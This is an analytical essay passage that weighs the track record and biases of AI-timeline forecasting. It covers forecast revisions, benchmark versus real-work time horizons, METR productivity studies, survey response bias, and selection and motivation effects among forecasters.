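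Since April 2025, the direction of the revisions has been much harder to predict. Both men moved their forecasts later between April and November 2025, so anyone who extrapolated would have expected further delays, but by April 2026 both had moved them earlier. The reversals suggest that the two men respond to evidence, but also that they give a lot of weight to the latest few months, which is risky when progress is uneven.

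The size of a forecaster's changes can also be a sign of a problem. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of p, the squares of all later changes, up to the day the question resolves, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave at most a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so the squares of his later changes should add up to at most about 0.20 on average. If his November figure was 65%, the top of the group's range, and he got there in a single jump from 27%, the square of that change would be about 0.14, which is large but not excessive. His dates seem to have swung wildly partly because a median can move by years when the underlying probabilities change moderately.

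Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the November change was predictable because the AI companies had been warning of it for some time, so anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake earlier. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, although Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's report.

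That estimate came too late for the August forecasts, and the earlier evidence was weaker than it looks. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing that AI had more than doubled its researchers' productivity. Under Cotra's formula, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by about 1.4x, and overall progress by only 1.2x or 1.3x. Kwa's figure was a minimum, so the true effect could have been much larger, and the figure was consistent with Greenblatt's range. Forecasters in August had good reason to expect some acceleration, but less reason to expect 1.7x. Giving 1.7x a probability below 4% was still too confident, because the measurements were so uncertain.

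Tadepalli makes the opposite criticism, that people are now changing their minds too quickly. If he is right, the group will probably next revise its forecasts towards later dates, and its members should already have moved their forecasts part of the way.

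## Whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions

Almost all scored AI forecasts covered the next one to three years and were about something easy to measure, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. People in AI safety need longer-term forecasts of what AI will do outside a test. A good short-term record can mislead them in two ways. Forecasting skill may fade over longer periods, or benchmark scores may rise as predicted while AI's ability to do real work lags far behind. Few studies have measured how fast skill fades, but there is much more evidence about the lag because OpenAI and Google published data on it in late 2026.

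### From near dates to distant ones

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament answered both short-term and long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divides them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compares the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

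People sometimes argue that good forecasters worry less about AI than safety researchers do, so safety researchers should worry less too. The tournament gives no support to that argument, or to its opposite. But it is weak evidence about whether skill carries over. Scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck, and luck pulls a measured correlation towards zero:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores)

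Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting skill. If reliability were 30% and the true correlation between skill and belief about some risk were 0.25, the tournament would have shown a correlation of about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship.

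The comparison would also miss some kinds of skill. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 5%. Skilled forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while half of the unskilled say 1% and half say 9%. The skilled forecasters are much closer to the truth, but both groups have the same average, so the correlation between skill and forecast is zero. A direct test requires long-term questions with known answers. The tournament's next batch of these, in 2030, will show whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

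#### Forecasts that are old enough to score

Researchers in other fields have scored some much longer forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) evaluates forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and which would see their borders change, within five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons.

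This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to infer long-term skill from short-term skill, and AI experts beat superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions. However, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. "No change" is a good first guess about which countries have nuclear weapons, since few acquire them in any decade, but it is a bad first guess about AI.

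When something grows exponentially, a small mistake about the growth rate causes a small error at first and a large one later. If a forecaster thinks time horizons double every four months, but they really double every five, the forecast is about 1.5 times too high after one year and eight times too high after five. The same mistake affects predicted dates less, since a level that requires 12 doublings arrives after five years instead of four. So if growth stays exponential, a short-term record is a better guide to someone's predicted dates than to their predictions of what AI will be like in a given year.

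People also disagree about how well past forecasters predicted technology in general. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of predictions made by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It found that Asimov and Clarke had been right a little less than half the time and Heinlein about a third of the time. Karnofsky (2022) concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the record did not justify dismissing long-range forecasts. The blogger Dan Luu (2022) disagreed in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He scored a different list, mostly of professional futurists, and found that most of them were usually wrong. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil as 7% accurate. Luu thought that the more accurate forecasters knew an industry in detail, while the worst applied one big idea to everything.

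Neither review can settle the question, because few of these writers gave probabilities. Whether being right 45% of the time is impressive or poor depends on how likely the predictions seemed at the time. Karnofsky and Luu also judged different people by different standards. Their disagreement is a good reason to prefer today's AI forecasters who publish probabilities, though nobody can score their longest-range forecasts for years.

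Readers also trust forecasters in one field because they were right in another. When Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) appeared on the blog Noahpinion, the introduction called him one of the world's greatest futurists because he had foreseen that solar power and batteries would become cheap. That success shows he understood the economics of energy technology, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will soon automate AI research. His more recent argument about benchmarks is better judged by its data.

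### From benchmarks to real work

Time horizons come from tests, but OpenAI and Google have also published data on how AI performs the work their own staff give it. In November 2026, Naam compared this data with 80% time horizons. He estimated a model's time horizon on METR's tests from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Source of the predicted 80% time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's real-work horizon | Multiple of Google's real-work horizon |
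|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark scores at the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The real-work horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google (26.7 hours divided by 133 and 177). Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data on real work when they built their models.

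The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest, because they compare a model's real work with its own benchmark scores. The ratios of 133 and 177 use the best scores at the time, so they may also reflect the difference between the strongest model and the ones staff were using.

An 80% success rate is a demanding standard, and AI looks much better at a lower one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work is therefore probably two or three hours, more than ten times its 80% horizon. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement and these figures can both be accurate if AI sometimes completes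 very long tasks but often fails at short ones.

#### Why the gap is so wide

Naam lists three replies to his argument, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor measure for this purpose. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that a higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, the way one more degree always means the same rise in temperature. Converting index points into hours assumes a relationship that may not hold for the newest models.

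METR's new tests provide a rough check. They put recent models at about a working week, or 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours. This is close to the six or seven hours implied by Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, but far below his 26.7 hours. So the smaller ratios look reasonable, and the larger ones are probably inflated.

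The second reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace makes this plausible. But a lead can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores suggest. It could only mean that the most advanced company's models have longer horizons than Naam's figures show. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month lead would make them about three times as long.

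The third reply, that some of the tasks are impossible, could explain much more. Staff may ask for something that nobody could do with the information or computer access provided. Suppose this is true of 15% of tasks. To succeed at 80% overall, AI must then complete 94% of the possible ones. On the kind of curve METR fits, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80% horizon five times too short, while shortening the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, AI would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

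Part of the gap also comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are as new to the project as a freelancer or new employee would be. People who already know the project work much faster. In its 2025 paper introducing time horizons, METR reported that contractors took five to 18 times as long as its regular programmers to fix a handful of problems in its own code. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how fast its own researchers work, a 12-minute task there might take a contractor one to three and a half hours. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

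The gap still matters to a company, because its staff know their projects and an AI that works like a capable newcomer cannot yet replace them. But the adjustments make it less likely that AI has merely learned to pass tests.

METR's other explanation is that its tasks are tidier than real work. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code or broken conventions.

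Training may widen this difference. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction. Kinniment and colleagues' November update for METR therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch AI. Six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, attempted some of the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

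#### Whether the gap is growing

Whether the gap is changing matters more to a forecaster than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, real work stays 18 months behind the benchmark, and forecasters can correct for the gap by adding that delay. If real-work horizons double half as fast, they will take three years to reach the benchmark's present level. By then the gap will have grown to more than 1,000-fold, and adding a fixed number of months will not correct the forecast.

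Naam believes the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. This is the most important part of his argument, but it rests on a few months of data from one company.

The tasks may also have changed during those months. Cotra described this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton University computer scientist who expects AI's effects to be gradual. They discuss measuring progress by the share of real programming problems that AI solves instead of people, but once AI can solve a certain kind of problem, people use it for all problems of that kind, and the ones left over are those it can't solve. OpenAI's researchers probably also give AI harder work as it improves, and OpenAI reports that its agents handle increasingly complex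 tasks. The success rate for tasks of a given length could then stay flat while AI gets better at every one of them.

Other evidence points towards a roughly constant gap. METR compared time horizons in several fields and found very different lengths but similar exponential growth. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". So judgement seems to be improving too, although METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. For now, a constant delay of a year or two is a reasonable assumption, but a longer one deserves serious weight.

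### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

Forecasters often deal with the gap by asking people who use AI every day. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Such estimates call for caution, because developers in METR's best-known experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still thought AI had reduced it by 20%.

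Experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. The sample was small, and the tools are now long out of date. Still, the programmers' mistake is striking because they were estimating work they had just done. They may have noticed how little effort a task took and overlooked the time they spent waiting for the AI and checking its output.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures probably understate the benefit. Many participants avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to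 measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore describes changes to the study's design.

The first trial is therefore poor evidence that AI slows programmers down today, but it remains good evidence that they can misjudge its effect, since they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes their research labour about 12 times as productive. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about eight. Nobody knows whether the error is larger or smaller with today's tools, but it would have to be much larger to change the conclusion that AI is helping a great deal.

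Measurements of a whole company avoid this problem, though they can be hard to interpret. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more computing power and investment.

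At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). This gives a different impression from the October report, but both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays the same. Something may also have changed between the two statements. But the October report described measurements, and a remark in an interview is not enough to overturn them.

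### Which conclusions a benchmark forecast can support

Benchmark forecasts are most useful for capabilities that are dangerous even when AI performs them unreliably. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan distinguishes between tasks where mistakes matter little and tasks where they have serious consequences. A company that lets AI manage its purchasing needs it to be right nearly every time. Someone searching for a weakness in a computer system can often fail repeatedly without losing much. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88%. Computers can also check many of the results. For this kind of threat, the 12-minute horizon at OpenAI is the wrong measure, and a safety researcher who waited for AI to become reliable at office work would prepare too late.

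A long time horizon is much weaker evidence that AI will replace workers. A 40-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an employee's job for a week. METR gives the same warning about an eight-hour horizon, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't score. Forecasts of unemployment need evidence from workplaces, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute.

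Forecasts that AI will automate AI research fall between the two. Much of the work is programming, which suits AI, but Narayanan argues that people too quickly assume that delegating tasks to AI means automating them, that automating tasks means automating the whole process, and that automating the process means faster progress. He points to software companies where AI now writes almost all the code, but which release products only moderately faster and still need people to do the work between the tasks. OpenAI also expects its overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

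Narayanan's precedent is a good reason to doubt that progress will jump as soon as AI does most research tasks. It is a less persuasive reason to expect no acceleration, because METR estimates that progress itself has sped up at Anthropic, and that is the last link in his chain before AI begins to improve itself. Before METR's assessment, Cotra asked him what he would think if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found AI managing teams and moving large sums of money, and he said this would substantially change his views. Nobody has reported anything that extreme, but that kind of evidence could decide between his view and hers in a way that benchmark scores could not.

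The step from automated research to superintelligence needs further assumptions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the findings at Anthropic led him to expect AI to automate AI research considerably sooner. But he changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Continued acceleration depends on whether better AI can keep improving algorithms without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed rules out the most pessimistic views about computing power, but shortages could still slow progress later.

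In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Williams makes a related distinction between the direction in which AI is heading and how fast and how far it will go. Successful benchmark forecasts are good evidence about direction, and reasonable evidence about speed over the next year or two on tasks that a computer can check. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will outperform experts at everything, so a forecast of that date needs a separate argument. Davidson's case for concern doesn't depend on such a date, however, because he expects the automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster even without runaway acceleration.

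## Selection effects: who joins, who answers and who is remembered

People with short timelines are more likely to join the safety community, so its average timeline could be too short even if all its members reason well. Surveys can distort the picture further if people with certain views are more likely to answer. Reputation distorts it too, because the public hears mostly about forecasters who turned out to be right. These problems are separate, so a survey that every member answered would still describe an unrepresentative field, and some famous forecasters could have been merely lucky even if the field were representative.

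### Who joins

A simple model shows how much entry into the field alone could matter. Suppose people's estimates of the number of years until advanced AI are log-normal (their logarithms form a bell curve), with a median of 20 years. The standard deviation is 0.7 in natural-log units, so about two-thirds of people answer between 10 and 40 years. Everyone has seen the same inconclusive evidence and weighed it sensibly. The third with the shortest timelines (everyone who says less than about 15 years) then goes to work on AI safety.

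On average, the lowest third of a bell curve lies 1.09 standard deviations below the middle, so the average opinion among those who join is:

20 years × e^(−0.7 × 1.09) ≈ 9 years

Among people who stay out of the field, the geometric mean forecast for advanced AI is 29 years. A geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples. A newcomer to the field would find that everyone there expected advanced AI within 15 years and might take this agreement as evidence, although nobody had reasoned badly or learned anything by joining.

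The result depends on how strongly opinions affect the decision to join:

| Who joins | Average timeline inside the field |
|---|---|
| The 5% with the shortest timelines | 5 years |
| The third with the shortest timelines | 9 years |
| People below the median are three times as likely to join as those above it | 15 years |
| People below the median are twice as likely to join as those above it | 17 years |

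A strict cut-off is unrealistic, because people also choose careers for their skills, salaries and friends. But far fewer than a third of the people who could have joined the safety community did, so selection could still be strong. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within about five years, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance within 24 years. Strict selection could explain that whole difference, but mild selection could explain only a small part.

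A member of the community can accept this arithmetic and still draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose a third of the people joined because they had studied better evidence, which pointed to nine years. An observer would see the same gap, with nine years inside the field and 29 outside, but the insiders would be right. The observer therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether the community is biased or well informed.

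#### Gaps between groups of experts

Such gaps existed long before today's language models. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how likely they were to greatly surpass people within 30 years after that.

| Group | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
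|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 50% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it about ten years sooner than the most-cited authors did. They were also more willing to answer, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted their conferences, and so supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The combined median was 2040, although the other three groups all gave 2048 or later. It was earlier both because of who chose to enter the field and because of who chose to answer.

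An older analysis, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, found a larger gap in a collection of public predictions. AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers, who expected it sooner than people outside the field. The analysis argues that optimists are more likely to enter AI, and especially AGI research, but concedes that greater expertise could also explain the differences. The evidence was thin, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

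AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. This is sensible because the people who stay out are unrepresentative too. In the model above, the two groups' forecasts are 20 years apart, but the insiders are only 11 years below the population average.

The conclusion that AI experts probably expect human-level AI too soon has not fitted their recent record on capabilities. For example, their forecast of when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem was about 28 years too late. They may well have expected faster progress than people who never entered the field, but they still greatly underestimated it. A reader therefore could not work out which way to correct a forecast from proof of a selection effect alone.

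Safety researchers also differ from other AI experts today. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, who rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 on "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", compared with 2.93 for people in industry and 3.18 for academics. They also agreed more that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.29 for industry and 2.40 for academics, so the groups disagree about the technology as well as about how much to worry.

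These averages are fragile. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The first statement also combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years could strongly disagree with it.

#### Telling selection from knowledge

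If insiders have better evidence, sharing it with outsiders should bring their views closer together. Field thinks unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism about AI risk, since 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. But when Field randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, their opinions barely changed. This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because people learn much less from a five-minute reading than from months of study, and these readings were mostly about risks, not dates.

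If learning about AI shortened people's timelines, veterans should expect HLMI sooner than newcomers. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on these forecasts. But the comparison covered only about 200 researchers, and someone can work on AI for decades without studying timelines.

Scored forecasts are the most direct test. If people have short timelines mainly because they are enthusiastic about AI, they should predict progress that is too fast and score worse than others. If they have better evidence, they should score better. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group did tend to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the scores were almost equal:

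| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score on the benchmarks | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | 0.023 |
| After 2030 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39): if the two groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would appear about 39% of the time. Given the p-value, the later group's true advantage was probably no more than about a quarter of a point. So in 2025, people with short timelines were neither much worse nor noticeably better than their peers at forecasting benchmarks.

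This counts against strong versions of both explanations, but only within the community. Nine-tenths of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "later" group's forecasts would seem early to an ordinary AI researcher. The result also covers only one year and five benchmarks that tend to rise together. In a year of faster progress, such as 2026, the more aggressive forecasters would probably have done better.

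Benchmark scores also don't test every reason for expecting AGI later. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. One of his main disagreements with Eli Lifland is about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every benchmark score as accurately as Lifland and still expect AGI decades later than he does.

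Superforecasters are a useful comparison group because they earned their status outside AI. Their median date for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success was 2028, which was earlier than the experts' median. The Forecasting Research Institute found a median of 2037 among the public. Evidently, people can expect rapid progress in programming without having chosen a career in AI. But the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, so their forecasts support the community's view of the next few years much more than its view of when AGI will arrive. Selection could still explain a large part of the difference between the two groups' AGI forecasts.

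### Who answers

A survey can misrepresent a group even if the group itself is unbiased. The AI Impacts surveys provide the best evidence on this, because their organisers know whom they invited. In 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients took part, compared with 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a response rate of about 20% and no worrying sign of response bias in a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

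In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic called 15% too low to support conclusions about the whole profession. Some medical journals want at least 60%, and researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the bias could plausibly be. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be:

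(40% ÷ 3) ÷ (40% ÷ 3 + 60%) ≈ 18%

Christiano thought a threefold difference very unlikely, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, and a difference of that size would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

The same reasoning applies to timelines. If AI researchers' opinions have the same spread as in the model of who joins, and those with shorter-than-median timelines were 1.5 times as likely to answer, correcting for this would move the 2047 date for HLMI to about 2050. If they were three times as likely to answer, it would move to about 2055. Both corrections are much smaller than the 17-year difference from rewording the question.

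#### What the organisers checked

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who answered the survey in 2023 and 589 who did not. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited.

One difference in response rates clearly affects the forecast dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, but were only 84% as likely as average to respond. They made up about 39% of those whose HLMI forecasts could be compared by region. Correcting for their low response rate would raise that share to 46% and make the average forecast less than a year earlier. This bias makes the published date slightly too late, whereas critics were concerned that worried researchers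 had answered more often.

The larger concern is the safety community. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace accepts that its members are probably over-represented, since many know about the survey and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But they can't be numerous, because only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them gave the earliest dates in the survey, removing them would only move the median to the current 54th percentile.

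Few people seem to have left because they disliked the questions. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but they can't rule it out, because two researchers of the same age, country and reputation may hold opposite views about AI, and only one of them may answer. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether this changes the results. If researchers who answered only for the larger payment gave the same dates as everyone else, the low response rate would matter much less. But higher pay may not persuade more people to answer. Grace told the critic that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

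Even if a survey perfectly represented AI researchers, they would still be a selected group, and a higher response rate would not change that. Another commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* remarked that "being an AI researcher selects for thinking AI is promising".

#### Surveys of the safety community

Surveys of the safety community are harder to check. The AI Digest recruited openly online, so nobody knows how many people saw its invitation or how their views compared with those of the people who answered. The respondents' median date of 2030 may therefore differ from the community's.

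Participation also fell during the survey. Epoch AI counts 380 answers to the question about machine-learning research but only 317 to the one about revenue. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. On the five benchmarks, these intervals contained the true value 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. On revenue, the figure was only 58%.

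Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval. Those who did may have been more practised forecasters than the rest, so the benchmark result is weak evidence that the community as a whole is well calibrated.

### Who is remembered

Suppose 100 people guess the answers to five yes/no questions, each with even odds. One person's chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is:

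1 − (31/32)^100 ≈ 96%

On average, three of the 100 people will have a perfect record. If journalists interview only those three, readers will hear from three apparently brilliant forecasters and none of the other 97.

The chance that someone with a perfect record is skilled depends on how common skill is, so it can be far below 97% even though luck produces such a record only 3% of the time. Suppose five of the 100 are skilled and have an 80% chance of getting each question right, while the other 95 guess. On average, 1.6 skilled people and three guessers will get all five right. A perfect record then raises the chance that someone is skilled from 5% to about 36%. That is a large increase, but a person with a perfect record should expect to get about 61% of the next set of questions right.

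AI questions overlap, which makes this problem worse. Someone who always predicts fast progress can get all five right in a fast year with a single correct judgement. The bold forecasters who look best after 2026 may therefore owe much of their success to the pace of progress that year.

The same selection can happen within one person's predictions. Someone who guesses on 20 even-odds predictions has a better than 99% chance of getting at least five right. If admirers quote only five of the correct ones, the record looks perfect even if every quote is accurate.

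Forecasts of AGI's arrival are especially prone to this. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029, Lifland's was 2060, and other people had published dates across most of the century. Whenever AGI arrives, somebody will have named roughly the right year. People will celebrate Kokotajlo's foresight if it arrives in 2029, and they may rediscover Lifland's old forecast if it arrives in 2060. Getting one date right will not show which of them had the better method. Comparisons with inventors whom experts wrongly doubted have a similar flaw, because they leave out the many whom experts rightly doubted.

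#### What registration adds

A forecast registered in advance has a fixed date and wording, so nobody can reinterpret a vague remark after the event. If the forecaster registers a whole set of predictions, readers can count the misses as well as the hits. If everyone answers the same questions, readers can also see how many people tried to predict each outcome.

The AI Digest survey did all of this. Its leaderboard ranked 413 people, including those who did badly, which makes a high place easier to interpret. Someone would come third even if everyone were guessing, so third place is weak evidence of skill in a person whom readers notice only because of it. It is stronger evidence for someone they had already picked out. Epoch AI mentions that Peter Wildeford, already known as a top forecaster, came 14th. If everyone were guessing, a person named beforehand would finish in the top 14 only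 about 3% of the time.

Even this example is partly selected, because Epoch AI chose which well-known entrants to mention. A stricter test would list the respected forecasters before the results came in and then report how all of them did.

The AI Digest also ran a survey for 2026, which will show whether the people who did well in 2025 can do so again. Forecasts of AI capabilities tended to miss in opposite directions in the two years, so anyone who ranks near the top in both will have done more than consistently predict faster or slower progress than others.

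## Motivated reasoning and incentives

Members of the safety community have reasons to want their forecasts to come out a certain way. Short timelines make their work seem more important, while long ones sound more sensible to outsiders and leave more time to solve the problem. Critics have accused AI forecasters of bias in both directions. Nobody can observe motives directly, but most would tend to make forecasts too early or too late, and comparing past forecasts with what happened can reveal such a pattern.

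Motivated reasoning is letting a wish influence how one weighs evidence, usually without noticing. It differs from honest error and from strategic overstatement, in which people say something they don't believe. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all publicly predict AGI by 2029. Ana used an outdated growth rate. Ben looked hard for flaws in every argument for a later date but accepted the arguments for an early one with little scrutiny. Carla expects AGI in 2035 but says 2029 because she is raising money. Better data would help Ana but not Ben, while Carla only needs an incentive to report what she already believes. A reader can't tell from the date alone how each of them arrived at it.

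### Motives for early and late dates

| Motive | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Wanting one's work to be important | Earlier |
| Attracting grants, investors or press coverage | Earlier |
| Hoping to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI | Earlier |
| Wanting credit soon for a correct prediction | Earlier |
| Wanting to seem respectable | Later, where most experts expect AGI late |
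| Fear of what advanced AI will do | Later |
| Wanting enough time for one's research to matter | Later |
| Not wanting to be proved wrong during one's career | Later |

Some of these motives can push forecasts earlier or later. People who want to be respected drift towards their colleagues' views, which in today's safety community may mean forecasting an early date. A frightened person may also exaggerate to warn others.

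Critics can find a motive to fit any date an AI forecaster gives. Scott Alexander lists the common accusations on Astral Codex Ten. Critics say that forecasters are building hype or trying to scare people, that they predict AGI too far in the future for anyone to check, or that they predict it soon enough that they personally will live forever.

#### The charge of hype

The usual charge of motivated reasoning is about money. Fortune (2025) reported that many academic researchers saw company leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, extends the charge to warnings, arguing that predictions of disaster also attract press coverage and impress investors.

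*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) calls safety researchers' warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is. Its targets include Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and gave a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. The charge is strongest if it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Journalists repeat alarming numbers and investors like powerful products, so an AI company loses little by employing people who sincerely hold alarming views.

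But Jones's other main example, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic over his fears, so he was unlikely to be promoting the company. Jones also wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Four weeks later, METR published its estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

#### The charge of respectability

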